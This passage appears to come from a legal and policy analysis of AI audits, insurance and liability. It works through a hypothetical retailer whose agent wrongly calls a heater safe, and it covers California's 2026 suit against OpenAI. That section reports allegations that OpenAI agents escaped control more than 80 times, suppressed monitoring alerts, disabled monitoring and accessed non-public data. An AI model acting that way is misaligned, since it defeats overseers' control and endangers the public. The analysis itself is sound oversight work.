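| California SB 813 | Nothing by right | A designated organisation, if the company hires one | No control by the company; fee can't depend on the result |
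| California AB 1405, from 2029 | A report to the client that lists gaps in access | A registered auditor | No review of its own work; no recent employees of the client on the team |
| New York, from 2027 | Published reports and a filing with the state | The state and the public | None, since there is no auditor |
| EU AI Act, enforced since August 2026 | Documents on demand, then access to the model | The Commission or experts it appoints | Independent of every AI provider |
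| White House Accord | Whatever access the company agrees to | An outside auditor or evaluator | "Independent", with no common standard |

The penalties vary even more. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation. The EU can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access. A developer with an annual turnover of $20 billion could therefore be fined up to $1 million for a first violation in Illinois and up to $600 million in the EU.

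More American audit rules seem likely. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that California's laws are groundwork for later requirements and that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit". That may be a little early, since the Illinois audits begin in 2028 and California's registry in 2029.

### The insurer's claim against the retailer

Suppose the retailer applies for insurance in October and writes on the form that its monitor catches 80 per cent of harmful conversations. That figure comes from a test in March, and the monitor now catches only 40 per cent. In December the agent tells a customer that a heater with a frayed cord is safe, and her house burns down. She claims $1 million.

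The wrong figure affected the price. At 40 per cent sensitivity, the same flags imply twice as many harmful conversations, so an insurer that priced in proportion to the number of harmful conversations would have charged $1,123,200 instead of $561,600.

Cancelling a policy ends cover only from that day on, so it doesn't release the insurer from paying for earlier losses. Rescinding undoes the policy from the start, so the insurer returns the premium and owes nothing, even for losses that have already happened. American insurers can generally rescind if the applicant misstated something material, meaning that the truth would have changed the insurer's decision to offer cover or the price it charged. In some states they must also show that the applicant meant to deceive. In Illinois an honest mistake can be enough if it materially affected the risk.

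Cyber insurers have already rescinded policies over inaccurate applications. International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, told Travelers on its application that it protected privileged access with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. After a ransomware attack in 2022, Travelers found that the company used it only for the firewall and not for its servers. Travelers sued to rescind the policy, and the company agreed within about two months. Because they settled, no judge ruled on the disputed facts, so the case shows that insurers will try to rescind policies but is weaker evidence that courts will let them.

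The retailer's position is different because sensitivity is an estimate. A company either has multi-factor authentication on its servers or it doesn't, but a monitor's sensitivity depends on the test cases. The retailer would have been much safer writing "In March, our monitor caught 320 of 400 test cases", which remains true even if the monitor now performs differently. Even that statement could mislead if the retailer already had September's much worse result and left it out.

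British law treats honest mistakes less harshly. Under the Insurance Act 2015, if the insurer would have charged more but otherwise offered the same terms, it reduces the claim to match the fraction of the proper premium it received. The retailer paid half the premium it should have, so the insurer would pay $500,000 of the $1 million. This seems a better rule for AI measurements, because a company that tests its monitor honestly but badly doesn't lose all its cover.

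An insurer that learns it has grounds to rescind a policy but keeps collecting premiums may lose the right to rescind. An insurer that asks for a monthly data feed therefore needs someone to read it. If the model provider's telemetry in that feed had shown since October that the monitor was failing, the retailer would argue that the insurer knew and kept collecting premiums.

### The customer's claims

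The customer never saw the 80 per cent figure, so she can't say it misled her. She would argue that the retailer was careless, either in letting the agent answer questions about electrical safety or in not noticing that it answered them badly. The retailer is unlikely to avoid liability by blaming the software. In the Air Canada case, the Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

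The monitor's quality matters only if a better one would have prevented the fire. A flag raised that evening wouldn't have helped, because the retailer's staff review flags days later. But suppose the agent had given another customer the same answer in November and the monitor had missed it. Out of every 100 harmful conversations, a monitor with 40 per cent sensitivity misses 60. A monitor with 80 per cent sensitivity misses only 20, so it must catch at least 40 of those 60. It would therefore have had at least a 67 per cent chance of flagging the November answer. Civil courts usually ask whether something is more likely than not, so that is enough for this step. She would still have to show that staff would have read the flag and fixed the agent before December, and that a reasonable retailer would have had a monitor that good. The retailer's own form would help her show the last point.

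Her claim against the model provider is harder to predict. She could argue that the provider was negligent or that it sold a defective product, but American courts haven't settled when software counts as a product. The provider would reply that the retailer wrote the agent's instructions and made the agent available to customers. That defense would be weaker if 50 other retailers had already reported the same kind of answer from the same version of the model.

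The law is more settled in Europe. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. If an injured person presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A European retailer therefore couldn't rely on a lack of logs to protect it.

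### Who can sue the auditor

Suppose the retailer had hired an auditor who accepted the 80 per cent figure without repeating the test and put it in a signed report. The retailer, the insurer and the customer have all lost money, but they don't have the same legal rights against the auditor.

The retailer has a contract with the auditor and can sue for careless work. But the auditor would answer that the wrong number came from the retailer. The contract also probably limits damages, often to a multiple of the fee.

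The insurer had no contract with the auditor whose report it relied on. In *Bily v. Arthur Young*, a 1992 case about investors who had trusted a company's audited accounts, California's highest court decided that an auditor's general duty of care extends only to its client. Outsiders can still sue over a careless misstatement if the auditor meant to influence them in a particular transaction. New York requires more, including some conduct by the auditor that links it to the outsider. Before issuing a policy, an insurer could avoid most of this uncertainty by asking the auditor for a letter agreeing that the insurer may rely on the report.

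The customer didn't rely on the report, which would normally defeat a claim for lost money, but courts are more willing to consider claims for physical harm. If a firm takes on safety work for someone else and does it carelessly, it can be liable to the people the work was meant to protect. A public certificate might give the customer another basis for suing. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a Californian court allowed a woman who had slipped in new shoes to sue the magazine publisher whose seal of approval had persuaded her to buy them. A customer who trusted a safety badge on the retailer's website could make a similar argument, though nobody can say yet whether it would succeed for an AI audit.

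The new statutes add little. In Illinois, the fines apply to developers, even though the lead auditor must sign the report. California's AB 1405 lets the state remove an auditor from its registry and refer it to the Attorney General, but doesn't give clients or victims a right to sue. The bill's most useful contribution may be its requirement to keep documents for ten years, because a court could use them to see whether the auditor had tested a figure or copied it.

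Auditors therefore have little reason to check a client's number unless an insurer has made clear that it will rely on the report. An auditor that writes "management reports 80 per cent, which we did not test" has probably protected itself from liability, so insurers should look for sentences like that.

### Flags as evidence of what a company knew

The retailer could have been in more trouble if the monitor had caught the November answer than if the monitor had missed it. The customer's lawyers could obtain the review records before trial and might find that the monitor flagged the answer on Friday, 6 November, and that an employee marked it as reviewed in the same second as 200 others. They could then argue that the retailer knew about the danger and ignored it, whereas without the flag they would have to argue that the retailer should have known. In many American states, a jury can also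 award punitive damages on top of compensation for the loss if the defendant consciously disregarded safety.

However, one flag is weak proof of knowledge. Two-thirds of the retailer's 3,000 monthly flags are false alarms, so the retailer could say its staff had no reason to treat this one as urgent. That defence is much stronger if the records show that staff followed a sensible system, such as reading flags about possible injuries first, than if they show someone closing flags just to clear the list.

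Governments already make arguments of this kind against AI developers. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI, accusing it of ignoring warnings from inside and outside the company (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). British Columbia has sued over a school shooting, alleging that OpenAI failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT (AFP, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026).

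A company can be liable for failing to look for problems, even though its lawyers might conclude from these cases that it should measure less. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Most tugs lacked them, but the court decided that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt an available precaution. Monitors for AI agents are now common enough that a customer could make the same argument against a retailer that doesn't use one.

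The incentive to measure less is stronger for a company that already has a monitor. A court would probably notice if the retailer had no monitor, but not if it tested the monitor once a year instead of every quarter, or kept one month of logs instead of 12. Verifiers most need those tests and records.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The Attorney General, Rob Bonta, alleges unfair and deceptive business practices and a public nuisance. His office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

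Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI. According to the complaint, the company told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also relies on OpenAI's early October report that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and on its research finding a month later that more capable models are harder to supervise (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). American courts generally allow a company's own statements as evidence against it.

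IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that OpenAI itself reported the 80 incidents and that they aren't 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor, although Bonta's description of the attack as "only one of 80 known incidents" suggests that they were all similar. A developer with a narrower definition of "losing control" would have reported fewer incidents.

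When OpenAI learned of earlier incidents will matter as much as how many there were. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, a month before the attack. If OpenAI knew about this in June, that is good evidence that it could have foreseen the July attack. If it learned only from a later review, the June incident is not evidence of what the company knew, although the state could still argue that better monitoring would have revealed the incident. An incident record should therefore include both the date of the event and the date the company discovered it.

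OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since the attack. Other developers will notice that publishing these reports didn't prevent a lawsuit, and some may publish less. Staying silent would also have been risky, though, because Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and hiding the true extent of its violations as well. That claim could give the White House Accord some legal force, since a company that publicly promises independent assessments and doesn't arrange them might face a similar claim of deception.

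No court has ruled on any of this. The state is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, which would come to $200,000 each if a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations. A court could count differently, for example by the number of people misled. The state also wants a judge to make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it works. Those orders would probably cost the company far more than the penalties.

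### Whether the law should protect companies that measure

Companies can already get some protection through legal privilege, which lets them withhold from the other side certain communications with lawyers and work done to prepare for a lawsuit. The retailer's lawyers could commission the sensitivity test in the hope that a bad result would stay confidential. This might encourage a company to look harder for problems in its own systems.

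Having lawyers commission an investigation doesn't reliably keep the results privileged. After Capital One's 2019 data breach, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over an investigator's report that its lawyers had commissioned, because the bank would have needed much the same report for business reasons. The case for protecting routine monitoring logs is even weaker. If privilege did apply, verifiers would be worse off, because the company would have a bad result that nobody outside could see. Showing the result to its insurer could also forfeit the privilege, which would give the company a legal reason not to share it.

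A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets a defined standard. Ohio's gives businesses a defence in data breach cases if they follow a recognised security framework. California considered something similar for AI. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes an earlier version of the bill in which certification could have helped shield developers in civil suits. The law that passed offers much weaker protection. If an AI system causes harm, an audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

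California's final wording is better than a full safe harbour, under which the retailer could have obtained a certificate based on the wrong 80 per cent figure, and the customer would have lost her claim as a result. Companies would also look for the most lenient auditor. But the final wording does little to encourage measurement, since a court may treat a good audit as evidence for the company and a bad one as evidence against it.

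A narrower protection could keep most of the benefit. American courts already tend to exclude evidence of repairs made after an accident when a plaintiff offers it to prove negligence, because admitting it might discourage companies from making repairs. Legislators could treat a sensitivity test the same way if the company reported the result to its insurer or regulator within, say, 30 days and acted on it. The customer could still use the flags, the transcripts and the agent's answer. Losing one useful document would be a real disadvantage to her, but without the protection the company might never have run the test.

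The retailer and its insurer could also agree on something like this without a new law. The insurer would promise not to rescind the policy over an honest error in the sensitivity figure, and the retailer would promise to test every quarter and report every result. A poor result would raise the premium. The insurer's promise wouldn't apply if the retailer hid a result.

In Illinois, developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it happened, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The reports are exempt from public records requests, but the state will publish anonymised totals each year from 2029.

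The definition is arguably too narrow. Most of the listed incidents involve death, injury or a disaster that harms more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face would count only if a model had deceived its developer to get round its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of such a disaster. OpenAI could argue either way on whether the attack met that test. The fire at the customer's house would count only if somebody could call it a loss of control, and even then the duty would fall on the model's developer, not the retailer.

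The duty to report also starts only when the company learns of an incident, so a company that monitors less has less to report. To prevent this, legislators would also have to require monitoring and record-keeping. Illinois does so only loosely, by requiring developers to describe how they identify incidents and then do what they describe.

A third problem is who receives the reports. In Illinois they go to the state's emergency management agency and to the Attorney General, the only official who can sue under the Act, so a developer that reports a borderline incident is informing the office that could sue it. The Act protects statements about catastrophic risk that were reasonable and made in good faith, but the Attorney General can still use an accurate report as evidence of some other violation. In aviation, voluntary reports go to NASA instead of the regulator, and the regulator generally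 doesn't penalise an unintentional violation that a pilot reports within ten days. Illinois could adopt that arrangement for near misses and keep the Attorney General's direct access to reports of incidents in which someone was hurt.
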